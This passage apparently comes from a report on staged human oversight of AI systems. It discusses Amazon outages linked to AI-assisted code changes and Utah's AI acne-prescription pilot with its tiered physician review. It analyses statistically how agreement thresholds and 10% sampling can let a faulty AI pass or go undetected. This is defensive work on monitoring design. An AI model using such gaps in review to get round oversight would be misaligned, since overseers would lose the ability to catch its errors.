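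A second article by Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages. The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. This shows that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider problem, but it does not confirm that the problem existed.

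Amazon does confirm that it added mandatory peer review for production access after an earlier disruption at its cloud business, AWS. The rule applies whether or not the engineer used AI.

If Amazon's account of the shopping-site incident is correct, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered it, because a person made the change after reading bad advice. A rule based on blast radius would have applied regardless of who or what wrote the change. It is also easier to enforce, since a gate can check which systems a command affects but often can't detect whether AI helped write it.

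### Reducing review as evidence grows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined because there was too much to review. The US state of Utah is trying to reduce it in planned stages. On October 5, 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages:

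| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews all of them weekly |
| After 500 | A physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

To move to the next stage, the pilot must meet accuracy requirements as well as reach a set number of patients. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a case in which it should refer an unsuitable patient to a physician. The state must then approve the next stage. A physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, so the company is not the only judge of its own system.

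By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%. The pilot's standard is looser, because if physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An AI whose true agreement rate was only 90% would still have a 6% chance of passing. Automation bias could raise the measured agreement further if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

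Only unsuitable patients test the hard-stop requirement, so it is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients are unsuitable and the AI refers all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A team that loosens review of an agent's changes in this way should count the dangerous changes separately, and plant some if too few occur on their own.

Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is acceptable in this pilot mainly because the harm is usually mild. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standard required of people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets an initial term of 12 months and specifies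 that the state does not endorse the company's use of AI.

The last stage would detect a new fault slowly. With a random sample of 10%, a fault has to affect about 22 patients before the sample has a 90% chance of including one of them, and the monthly check could then add several weeks. For an agent that makes 200 changes a day, a team could review 20 of them every afternoon in a little over three hours. The team should return to approving every change in advance if it finds a serious error in the sample or if the agent's model changes.
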